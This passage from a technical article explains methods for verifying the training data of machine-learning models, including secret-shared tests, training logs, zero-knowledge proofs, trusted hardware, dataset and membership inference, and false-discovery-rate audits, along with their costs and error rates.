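|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, share of women | 1.3 s | 1,367 s | 229 GB |
| Census, share of white people | 1.5 s | 1,081 s | 874 GB |
| Census, share of women | 1.7 s | 2,110 s | 1,438 GB |

Counting is cheap because each server can add its shares on its own. Multiplication is harder. If the servers hold shares of two hidden numbers *a* and *b*, the product is

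(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

Neither server has both factors of either middle term, so they have to exchange messages to calculate these terms. Training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications.

Ordinary training took about 10 seconds for each X-ray shadow model and 3 seconds for each census model. If the hardware was comparable, training on shares was therefore roughly 130 times slower for the X-ray models and 360 to 700 times slower for the census models. A slow connection would slow it further, since sending 1,438 GB at one gigabit per second takes more than three hours.

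These networks were also very small. The census models had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. For the X-rays, the servers trained only three layers, of 128, 64 and 1 neurons, on top of the fixed image network. The X-ray models probably needed less communication because they trained on up to 8,192 records at a time, compared with 64 for the census, and so took far fewer steps. Duddu and colleagues don't explain why the two census tests, which used the same kind of network, needed such different amounts of resources. They left out the citation network because their software could not train that type of model on shares.

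### Appeals after a strict test

In one version of the hybrid scheme, the hospital sets the classifier's threshold so that the FAR is 5%. It accepts every model that passes, and a rejected developer can appeal to the cryptographic test. The expected cost per developer is

cost = *P*_inf · ω_inf + *P*_crypt · ω_crypt,

where ω_inf and ω_crypt are the costs of the two tests and *P*_inf and *P*_crypt are the shares of developers who take them. Every developer takes the classifier test, so *P*_inf is 1. Running a finished classifier costs almost nothing, so the expected cost is close to *P*_crypt · ω_crypt.

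Suppose again that 1,000 developers submit X-ray models and 500 of them comply. Here Duddu and colleagues use the classifier with adversarial training, which rejects 57% of compliant models at this threshold. The hospital therefore rejects 285 compliant models and 475 non-compliant ones. If the 285 compliant developers appeal and nobody else does, the FRR falls to zero and the FAR stays at 5%. The hospital then accepts 500 compliant models and 25 non-compliant ones, so about 5% of the accepted models are non-compliant, compared with 10% before the appeals. The expected time is 0.285 × 1,367, or about 390 seconds per developer.

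Duddu and colleagues also assume that only wrongly rejected developers appeal, since the others would fail again. But they calculate the expected time by setting *P*_crypt to the share of all developers who were rejected. In this example that share is 76%, which gives about 1,039 seconds per developer, nearly three times as long. Their published times are too high under their own assumption, though they would be right if every rejected developer appealed. Some non-compliant developers might well appeal if it were free. The hospital could discourage them by charging a fee and refunding it if the appeal succeeds.

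The time needed per developer depends heavily on the required proportion, because the classifier rejects compliant models more often when that proportion is in the middle of the range. For a requirement of about 30% women, it rejects only 1% of compliant models. If 500 of 1,000 developers are compliant, that means five appeals and an expected time of about 7 seconds per developer.

### Spot-checks after a lenient test

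The other version sets the FRR at 5% and makes rejection final. The hospital then runs the cryptographic test on a random sample of the models it has accepted. If it checks *N*_spchk models out of *N* submitted, the expected cost per developer is

cost = (*N*_spchk / *N*) · ω_crypt.

Suppose the classifier has accepted 100 models, 20 of them wrongly. If the hospital checks *n* of the 100, the probability that it finds exactly *t* of the 20 is

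P(*t*) = C(20, *t*) · C(80, *n* − *t*) / C(100, *n*),

where C again stands for the number of combinations. With 50 checks, the most likely result is 10 false accepts, and the number is between 6 and 14 about 98% of the time. With 10 checks, the probability of finding none is

80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095,

so the hospital finds at least one with a probability of about 90%.

Ten checks are therefore usually enough to show that some accepted models are non-compliant, but they leave about 18 of the 20 false accepts in place. On average, checking a given fraction of the accepted models removes the same fraction of the false accepts, so the hospital has to check half of the models to halve the FAR. Duddu and colleagues recommend at least as many checks as there are false accepts, a number the hospital can only estimate. In this example the minimum is 20 checks, which would most likely find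 only four false accepts.

Appeals can reduce errors with fewer cryptographic tests than spot-checks. With 500 compliant developers out of 1,000, the lenient threshold accepts 475 compliant models and 205 non-compliant ones, an FAR of 41%. To reduce the FAR to 5%, the hospital would have to spot-check about 600 of the 680 accepted models, and 25 compliant developers would still be wrongly rejected. The strict threshold with appeals reaches the same FAR with only 285 tests and no wrongful rejections, because developers know what is in their own data, so those who appeal are mostly the ones the classifier wrongly rejected. If all 760 rejected developers appealed, spot-checks would need fewer tests than appeals.

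A regulator might still use a few spot-checks to deter false claims. If it checks 10% of accepted models, a developer whose false claim passes the classifier has a 10% chance of being caught. The developer would lose on average by lying if the penalty is more than nine times the gain from an undetected lie. The regulator could also combine appeals with the lenient threshold, since only 25 compliant developers would need to appeal. Appeals suit a hospital buying a single model better than spot-checks do, because the hospital has no group of accepted models to sample from.

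### Checking a training log

The second stage could be another strong check, whose cost would then replace ω_crypt. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer hand over a log of the training run, containing the data, the code and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier sees everything in the log and has to keep it secret, so the method is ruled out if the hospital may not see patient records. The method might suit a regulator with the legal power to inspect them.

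The verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues instead repeat only a few segments and use a cheaper test for the rest. The cheaper test looks for overfitting to individual records. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on records never used in training) − (loss on *d*).

Here the *loss* measures the network's error. In GPT-2 and Pythia language models with up to a billion parameters, *M* was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the network trained on the record. If the developer skipped the record, *M* should not jump at that point.

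This also gives a limit on how many records the developer skipped. Half of the unused records have a jump in *M* below the median for unused records. If only 10% of the records in the log fall below that median, the developer can have skipped at most about 10/50, or 20%, of them. That limit is too loose for the hospital's purpose if all the skipped records are women's. If the log lists 500 women and 500 men, the training set could contain only 300 women and 500 men, which is 37.5% female. The hospital's regulator should therefore apply the test to the women's records separately.

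Some earlier proofs based on training logs turned out to be forgeable. Choi and colleagues' new checks caught all previously published attacks and added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run. But the researchers say that their method isn't provably robust and will probably miss changes to a few records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer can convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the dataset and one to the model. A commitment is a short code that hides the data but prevents the developer from changing them later. Melissaris and colleagues define a proof of training as a proof that the committed model is the output of a public training algorithm on the committed dataset. A second proof could show that half of the records in the same dataset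 are women's. These proofs need no outside servers, unlike the secret-shared test, and the developer can show them to any number of buyers.

Duddu and colleagues rejected this approach because no efficient proofs existed for neural network training. Later systems have made progress, but the proofs are still slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image network. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that cover every calculation in each step of low-rank fine-tuning for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that these proofs take 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. A buyer can usually check the finished proof in seconds.

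Melissaris and colleagues built their proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and is often used on tables such as census records. They check that each finished tree is the one the algorithm should have produced, without repeating the training. They also replaced ordinary arithmetic with a fixed-point version that always gives the same result, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

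*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds quotas on the data, which the proof enforces for each pass through the training set. A quota for women's records would suit the hospital well, because it would count how often training used them, not just how many were in the file. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that it does not give the size of the underlying model, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

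Liang and colleagues' approach takes less computation because it proves less. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof does not cover the training data, but a regulator without access to the weights could use it to run a loss test and be sure that the developer had not substituted another model. The loss test's error rates would stay the same.

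### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that runs a program without interference from the rest of the computer. The processor can then sign a certificate stating which program ran and what it produced. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) stress that a certificate for the sex ratio of a dataset means little without a second certificate for the training.

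Laminator, the hardware-based system from the same group, links the two with a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if any record changes. One certificate contains the dataset's hash and the share of women in the dataset. The other contains the hashes of the training dataset and the finished model. If the two dataset hashes match, the model was trained on the data that the first program counted.

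This fails if the developer resizes or cleans the X-rays between the count and the training, because that changes the hash. Asokan explains in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that PAL\*M, the group's newer system for language models, adds a certificate for the processing step to connect the count to the training.

The extra running time is small. According to Asokan, Laminator added at most 0.32% to the running time of training and 2.05% to the running time of the count. PAL\*M added 0.72% to 1.35% to fine-tuning when the dataset was stored on disk. Its count took 68% longer under the same conditions, but a developer needs to run the count only once per dataset.

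Duddu and colleagues had earlier ruled out trusted hardware because of *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A developer who trained a model on ordinary hardware could appeal by retraining it in the protected area, provided the hospital accepts the retrained model. Retraining there should be much faster than training on secret shares.

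The table compares the checks that cover the training data.

| Check | What it establishes | Whom or what the parties must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-shared test | The proportion, and that the model came from the counted data | Two servers that follow the procedure and don't collude | Three small layers |
| Training log (Choi and colleagues) | Strong evidence, but no proof, of which data the developer used | The verifier, who sees the data and weights | 1 billion parameters |
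| Zero-knowledge proof (*VeriLoRA*) | Correct fine-tuning on committed data; the proportion needs a further proof | Cryptographic assumptions | 13 billion parameters |
| Laminator | The proportion, and that the model came from the counted data | The chip maker and the security of the chip | VGG-16, an image network |
| PAL\*M | The same, for language models | The makers of the processor and the graphics chip | 8 billion parameters |

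### When the records are false

All of these checks assume the developer's records are accurate. A developer whose dataset is 20% women could relabel enough men as women to pass the count. Retraining would produce the same model, because the X-ray network doesn't take sex as an input. Duddu and colleagues argue that a developer who submits a different dataset does no harm, because the model then comes from data that meet the requirement, but this is true only if the labels are correct.

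*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for verified computation in general. A system can prove that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. The hospital could therefore ask for records signed by someone it trusts, such as the clinics that took the X-rays.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses signed datasets of this kind. Its proofs for language models take less than a second because they connect the model to the dataset without proving each training step. The guarantee is therefore weaker. It is statistical, and concerns whether the model could have reached its final state without exposure to the signed data. A developer who trained on a balanced signed dataset and then added thousands of unsigned male patients might still satisfy it. Combining signed records with a full proof of training would rule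 this out, but would require the computation to prove every training step.

Relabelling the developer's records can't change the attestation classifier's score, because the hospital trains the classifier on its own correctly labelled X-rays and relabelling doesn't change the model's weights. But in the hybrid scheme, a developer with false labels could fail the classifier's test and then pass the count on appeal. If a model gets a very low score from the classifier but passes the count, the hospital should have someone check a sample of the labels against the clinics' own records.

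## Testing whether one particular dataset was used

Suppose a clinic suspects that the developer trained the hospital's model on the clinic's archive without permission. The property to test is now whether the training data contained that archive, and the alternative is that the developer used similar X-rays of other patients. A test of proportions cannot distinguish these two cases. A cryptographic proof that the model was trained on a committed dataset might, but a developer accused of copying has little reason to provide one.

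The clinic now makes the claim instead of the developer, so the two errors mean different things. A false accept means that an honest developer is accused of copying, and a false reject means that real copying goes undetected.

### A test that answers "used" or "inconclusive"

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) designed a test for companies that suspect a rival of copying their model or its training data. The owner chooses a level α, such as 1%, and reveals at most *m* records. The test returns either "used" or "inconclusive", never "not used". If the suspected model is independent, the probability of "used" should be below α, so α is the highest FAR the owner allows for the claim. The FRR is the share of real cases of copying that come out "inconclusive", and α does not limit it.

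The evidence is each record's *margin*, which is how far the record has to change before the classifier changes its answer. Training tends to move the boundary between answers away from the training records, so their margins are larger. The test works as follows:

1. The owner takes a model it has trained on its own records and measures the margins of those records and of public ones. With white-box access, it searches for the smallest change that produces each wrong answer. With black-box access, it adds noise in a random direction until the answer changes, and repeats this for 30 directions.
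2. The owner trains a small scoring model to turn these distances into one score, which is lower for records used in training.
3. The owner measures and scores equal numbers of private and public records on the suspected model.
4. A *t-test* compares the two average scores. It gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not used the data. If the p-value is below α, the answer is "used".

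With only ten private images from CIFAR-10, the black-box method gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ for a network of a different design trained on the stolen images. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained on other images that the victim's model had labelled, and 0.675 for an independent network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, the p-value for the network trained on labels from the victim's model was about 0.1, so the test would be inconclusive at the usual significance levels.

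A simplified linear classifier shows why testing many records can work when testing one fails. Suppose each record has *D* columns of pure noise with variance σ². In a single pass over *m* records, the classifier adds each record, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to its weights. Because the weights include each training record, that record's expected margin is *D*σ² higher than a fresh record's. The other records add random variation with a standard deviation of about √(*mD*) · σ², so the increase is only √(*D*/*m*) standard deviations.

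With 900 noise columns and 50,000 records, that is 0.13 standard deviations, so a guess about one record is right only about 53% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 records removes most of the variation, so the test is almost always right.

### False accepts when two developers share a source

An owner who reveals only a few records loses most of that benefit. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, calculated the FAR for an owner who reveals *k* records and sets the threshold halfway between the results expected for a copied and an independent model:

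FAR = 1 − Φ(√(*kD*) / (2√(2*m*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. In the example above, revealing ten records gives an FAR of 44%. They also show that a classifier with a weak signal and many noise columns is inaccurate, so *D* may have to be small. With ten noise columns, revealing 10,000 of 50,000 records still leaves an FAR of 31%.

This calculation depends on the halfway threshold. An owner who fixed α at 5% would use a stricter threshold, and most of these false accepts would become "inconclusive". The formula therefore shows that a few records carry little information in the linear model, not that a correctly run test accuses many honest developers. Szyller and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least one half, two neural networks trained on separate samples from the same source have nearly the same expected margin on any record.

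Their experiment is stronger evidence against the test. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, trained the owner's network on one half and an independent network on the other, and used the official test images as the public records. With ten private images revealed, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's network and 10⁻⁸ for the independent one, so an owner would have accused the independent developer at any reasonable α. Revealing more images made the false result stronger. On CIFAR-100, the independent network's p-value was about 0.01.

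The independent network in the original experiments had passed, but it had trained on the public images used for comparison. It responded to those images as training data, which probably hid the problem.

Szyller and colleagues attribute the false accepts to the similar margins of networks trained on data from the same source. That can't be the whole explanation, because the independent network was trained on neither the owner's images nor the public ones and should have responded to both in the same way. Either the official training and test images differ slightly, or the scoring model, which was trained on the same two sets, learned some difference between them unrelated to training. Neither a larger scoring model nor more varied examples fixed the problem.

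Tests for individual records have a similar weakness. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often misclassify unused records as used when they resemble records that were used. They point out that a developer could discredit an auditor by demonstrating this in court.

A developer who did copy the data can also avoid detection. When Szyller and colleagues trained a network on stolen images with added noise of the kind that misleads classifiers, the p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test was inconclusive. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

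Another approach tests for the source itself. Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, compare the wording and meaning of a model's output with the owner's data. They report that this still works after a developer has paraphrased the records or trained a second model on the first one's output, both of which cause errors in tests for individual records. But their alternative hypothesis is that the model was trained on data from an unrelated source. The test could therefore count a developer who obtained other records from the same source as a user of the owner's data, which is the mistake the clinic needs to avoid.

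### The version for language models

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, first checked whether they could tell if a model had trained on a single text. One popular score, which averages the model's probabilities for the text's least likely words, turned out to detect the age of Wikipedia articles instead. It separated articles that the model had trained on from articles written after 2023 with an AUC of about 0.7 (0.5 is guessing), but the AUC was close to 0.5 when the used and unused articles came from the same period. When they replaced the used articles with unused ones of the same age and compared those with the post-2023 articles, the AUC was again about 0.7.

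Their own test combines weak evidence from many texts, in four stages:

1. An author gives an arbiter the published texts under suspicion and some private texts from the same distribution, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter divides each set into parts A and B.
2. The arbiter runs part A through the model and calculates 52 membership scores for each text.
3. A linear regression learns which scores best separate the published texts in part A from the private ones.
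4. The arbiter applies this regression to part B and runs a t-test on the results.

Fitting the regression on part A and testing on part B prevents chance patterns in part A from counting as evidence. The arbiter needs the probability the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services do not provide.

They tried the test on the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and has 20 sections. With 1,000 texts from each set and the largest model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every section that the model had trained on. It was above 0.1 in every comparison between two unused sets. The test is stricter than a threshold of 0.1 suggests, because they ran it on ten random divisions of the texts and combined the results as

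*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀).

When the ten separate p-values are small, the combined p-value is close to their sum, so it falls below 0.1 only if they average less than about 0.01.

The experiment had an ideal comparison set, because the Pile comes with held-out texts from the same sources. In practice, data owners rarely have one, because drafts contain more mistakes than finished chapters and later articles cover different events. Owners must also keep the comparison texts private, since a developer could train on them once they were disclosed.

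### How a small difference becomes a false accept

Suppose an author's published texts and private drafts both have membership scores with a standard deviation of 1, where a higher score means less familiar to the model. The model trained on neither set, but the drafts average 0.1 higher because they contain more typing errors. With *n* texts in each set, the t-test calculates

*t* = (average of drafts − average of published texts) / √(2/*n*),

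and at α = 5% it answers "used" if *t* is above about 1.65. The table gives the result when the measured difference is exactly 0.1, and the chance of a false accept when sampling varies.

| Texts in each set | *t* | p-value | Chance of a false accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | below 10⁻¹² | almost 100% |

More data makes the error worse, because the t-test detects a difference between the averages but not its cause. The difference would also be hard to notice beforehand, because a random draft would score above a random published text only 53% of the time if the scores follow bell curves.

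Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, found the same problem with real texts. They shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into training, unused and held-out sets. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the training set, then tested the unused posts against the held-out ones. With five passages from each post, the p-value was 0.002, even though a classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart (AUC 52%). With ten or more passages, the p-value was below 0.001.

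Since they had divided the posts at random, the most likely cause is that the t-test treated passages from one post as independent, although they share a topic and style. If their scores have a correlation of 0.1, 25 passages provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. Comparing whole posts would probably have avoided the false accepts, but would have left far fewer units to compare.

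Zhao and colleagues also warn that the owner could deliberately supply an unsuitable held-out set to win a claim. They propose generating the held-out texts with a model trained to complete passages from the owner's data. Generated text still differs from human text, so they train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspected model's membership scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must contain evidence that the text does not.

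### Audits of benchmarks

People often use dataset inference to check whether a developer trained on a *benchmark*, a set of questions for measuring a model's ability. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

The first experiments used the Pile, where the held-out data were suitable, and limited each set to 2,000 documents. The four-stage test detected 12 of the 16 used sets and wrongly flagged none of the 16 unused sets. It did worse on OLMo 2, an open model. At all three model sizes, it correctly detected that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, but it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, although the model had not trained on them. The comparison set in each case was the benchmark's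 own test questions, which may differ from its training questions in difficulty or style. In a separate trial with medical models, the test missed all seven that had trained on the MedQA-USMLE benchmark.

Generating held-out texts takes more data than most benchmarks contain. With 2,000 documents per set, the method of Zhao and colleagues detected none of the 16 used Pile sets and falsely flagged 4 of the 16 unused ones. The texts were so easy to recognise as generated that the membership scores added almost nothing. When Zarzecki and colleagues switched to a generator trained on nearly all of each section, the test no longer flagged any unused sets, but it still missed 9 of the 16 used ones.

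The third method, CoDeC, needs no held-out set. It puts one example from a dataset before another and counts how often this lowers the model's confidence in its predictions on the second. Frequent drops suggest that the model learned from the dataset during training. CoDeC gave nearly the same scores to the used and unused parts of the Pile, so it can suggest that a developer used a kind of data but can't identify which records were used.

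### Why a later test cannot guarantee its false-accept rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no test of this type can guarantee a low FAR for a large commercial model. The right comparison is with the model that the same developer would have produced without the disputed data. If *x* is that data and *D*₀ is the rest of the training set, the rate is

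FAR = Pr(the test answers "used" for *x*, given a model trained on *D*₀).

The probability is taken over the randomness of training. Estimating it directly would require training the model on *D*₀ many times, but the owner has never seen *D*₀ and could not afford the training anyway.

Testing the existing model on other unused records does not replace this. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that half of all models trained without *x* have a loss of 0 on it and the rest have a loss of 1, while every other unused record always has a loss of 1. A test that classifies a record as used if its loss is below 0.5 has an FAR of 50% for *x*. It makes no errors on the other unused records, so its FAR appears to be zero.

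Private drafts do not solve the problem completely either. Publishing a book leads to reviews, summaries and quotations, and a model may have trained on those but not on the book itself. The published text would then look more familiar than the drafts. If an author objects only to use of the book, a test result of "used" would be a false accept.

### Marking the data at random

An owner can get a guarantee by adding something random before releasing the data. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it calculates the suspected model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. It claims that the developer used the article only if the real number is among the first *k*. If there are *N* possible numbers, then

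FAR ≤ *k*/*N*.

The proof is by counting. For any given model, at most *k* of the *N* numbers can rank among the first *k*. If the model does not depend on which number the publisher drew, that number is one of them with probability at most *k*/*N*. With a billion possible numbers and *k* = 1,000, the FAR is at most one in a million. The argument works for any model and any training method. The publisher can estimate the number's rank from a random sample of alternatives.

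The guarantee covers only false accepts. The test can still miss a dataset that was used, because the developer might remove the numbers or the model might not memorise them. Marking many records helps when memorisation is weak. Suppose the clinic puts an independent random number in the text of each of 100 reports. If the developer used none of the reports, each real number has at most a 50% chance of ranking in the better half of its alternatives. The chance that 65 or more rank there is at most about 0.2%, so even a slight tendency for the real numbers to rank better can provide strong evidence across many reports.

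Zhang and colleagues recommend trying to extract the data from the model if it was already released without a watermark. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be chance. Many models trained on a text will not reproduce it, so this method can miss most cases. Zhang and colleagues also accept hidden watermarks as evidence, but an owner has to add them before releasing the data.

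### Identifying the documents that a developer used

A publisher with thousands of articles may want to know which ones a developer used. Testing each article at an FAR of 5% can produce a list that is mostly errors. If the developer used 100 of 1,000 articles and the test detects 23% of those, the list will contain 23 correct entries and about 45 false ones.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false entries on the list. In their framework, published in November 2026, an auditor does the following:

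1. The auditor divides each document into passages and combines several membership scores for each passage. This step requires some documents whose use or non-use is already known.
2. The auditor compares each passage with passages from unused documents to get a p-value *p*, and averages cot(π*p*) over the document. This function is very large when *p* is close to zero, so a few revealing passages can stand out in a long document.
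3. The auditor compares the document's score with the scores of *n* other unused documents, called calibration documents. If *b* of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1).
4. The auditor sorts the p-values of all *M* documents from lowest to highest and finds the last position *r* at which the p-value is at most *r* · *q*/*M*. The list contains the documents up to that position, and *q* is the limit on the false discovery rate.

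Suppose ten documents have p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.045 and six values above 0.2, and *q* is 10%. The limits for the first four positions are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the list contains three documents. Testing each document separately at 5% would have included the fourth. Testing many candidates requires many calibration documents. With 100 candidates, a document can make the list on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration documents.

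A separate test checks whether the scores of the whole collection differ from those of the calibration documents. It shuffles the documents between the two groups many times and measures how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The table compares the results for three kinds of data. The last column applies when the developer used half of the documents and *q* is 10%.

| Data | Used documents detected at 1% FAR | Used documents detected at 5% FAR | Used documents on the list |
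|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining | 16% | 23% | under 10% |
| Synthetic text, ten passes of fine-tuning | 15% | 39% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, two passes of fine-tuning | 53% | 82% | about 75% |

For the scientific papers, again with half of them used, the whole-collection test detected use in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a developer used some of a publisher's papers, but not which ones.

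Better membership scores would help here. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) repeatedly feed a model's output back into it, starting from the record under test. The output stays closer to that record if the model trained on it. Adding this evidence roughly doubled the share of used records detected at a 1% FAR and improved 118 of 122 combinations of test and model.

Stronger scores do not remove the need for suitable calibration documents. Niu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that these are *exchangeable* with the unused candidates, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of the scores. If the true distribution differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by δ. For example, if the scores of 100 independent documents are each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, as in the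 t-test example, δ can be about 0.38, which would raise a 10% limit to 48%. In their medical test, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed the measured false discovery rate above 10% when the developer had used only a tenth of the records.

Exchangeability is therefore the weak point that Zhang and colleagues identified, and random selection can again help. Before releasing an archive, the clinic could withhold the records of a random tenth of its patients for calibration. If the developer used no data from the archive or derived from it, the withheld and released records would be exchangeable, and the test of the whole collection would have a guaranteed FAR. To control errors in the list of individual records, the clinic would also have to assume that the developer did not pick records in a way related to their scores.

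### Estimating how much of a dataset a developer used

Courts may also ask how much of a dataset was used, since the amount copied from a work is a factor in American fair use law. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores of the owner's images as a mixture of scores from used and unused images, where π is the unknown share of used images.

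To imitate unused images, the method paraphrases the owner's images with a different type of image generator than the one under test. It also compresses and reconstructs the owner's images with part of the paraphrasing generator, so that both sets have similar artefacts. An algorithm then estimates π from the scores of the two sets.

With 1,000 images, the lowest average error was 6 percentage points for one of four autoregressive generators, which build an image step by step, and 8 to 11 points for the other three. For the one diffusion model, it was 22 points. Always answering 50% would give an average error of about 25 points if the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the estimates for the diffusion model were hardly useful. For one large generator, the method took 42.5 minutes, whereas an earlier method, DUCI, would have needed more than 1,500 hours to train a single shadow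 model.

Imperfect imitations distort estimates of small shares most. Suppose used images have an average score of 2 and unused ones 0, but the imitations average −0.2. An auditor who places the average score of the owner's images on the scale from −0.2 to 2 would estimate 36% when the true share is 30%, and 9% when the developer used none of them. Łapacz and colleagues also found that estimates based on imitations were too high when the true share was small, though reconstructing the owner's images reduced the error. They did not test a true share of zero, so an owner should establish that the developer used the dataset at all before relying on an estimate of how much of it was used.
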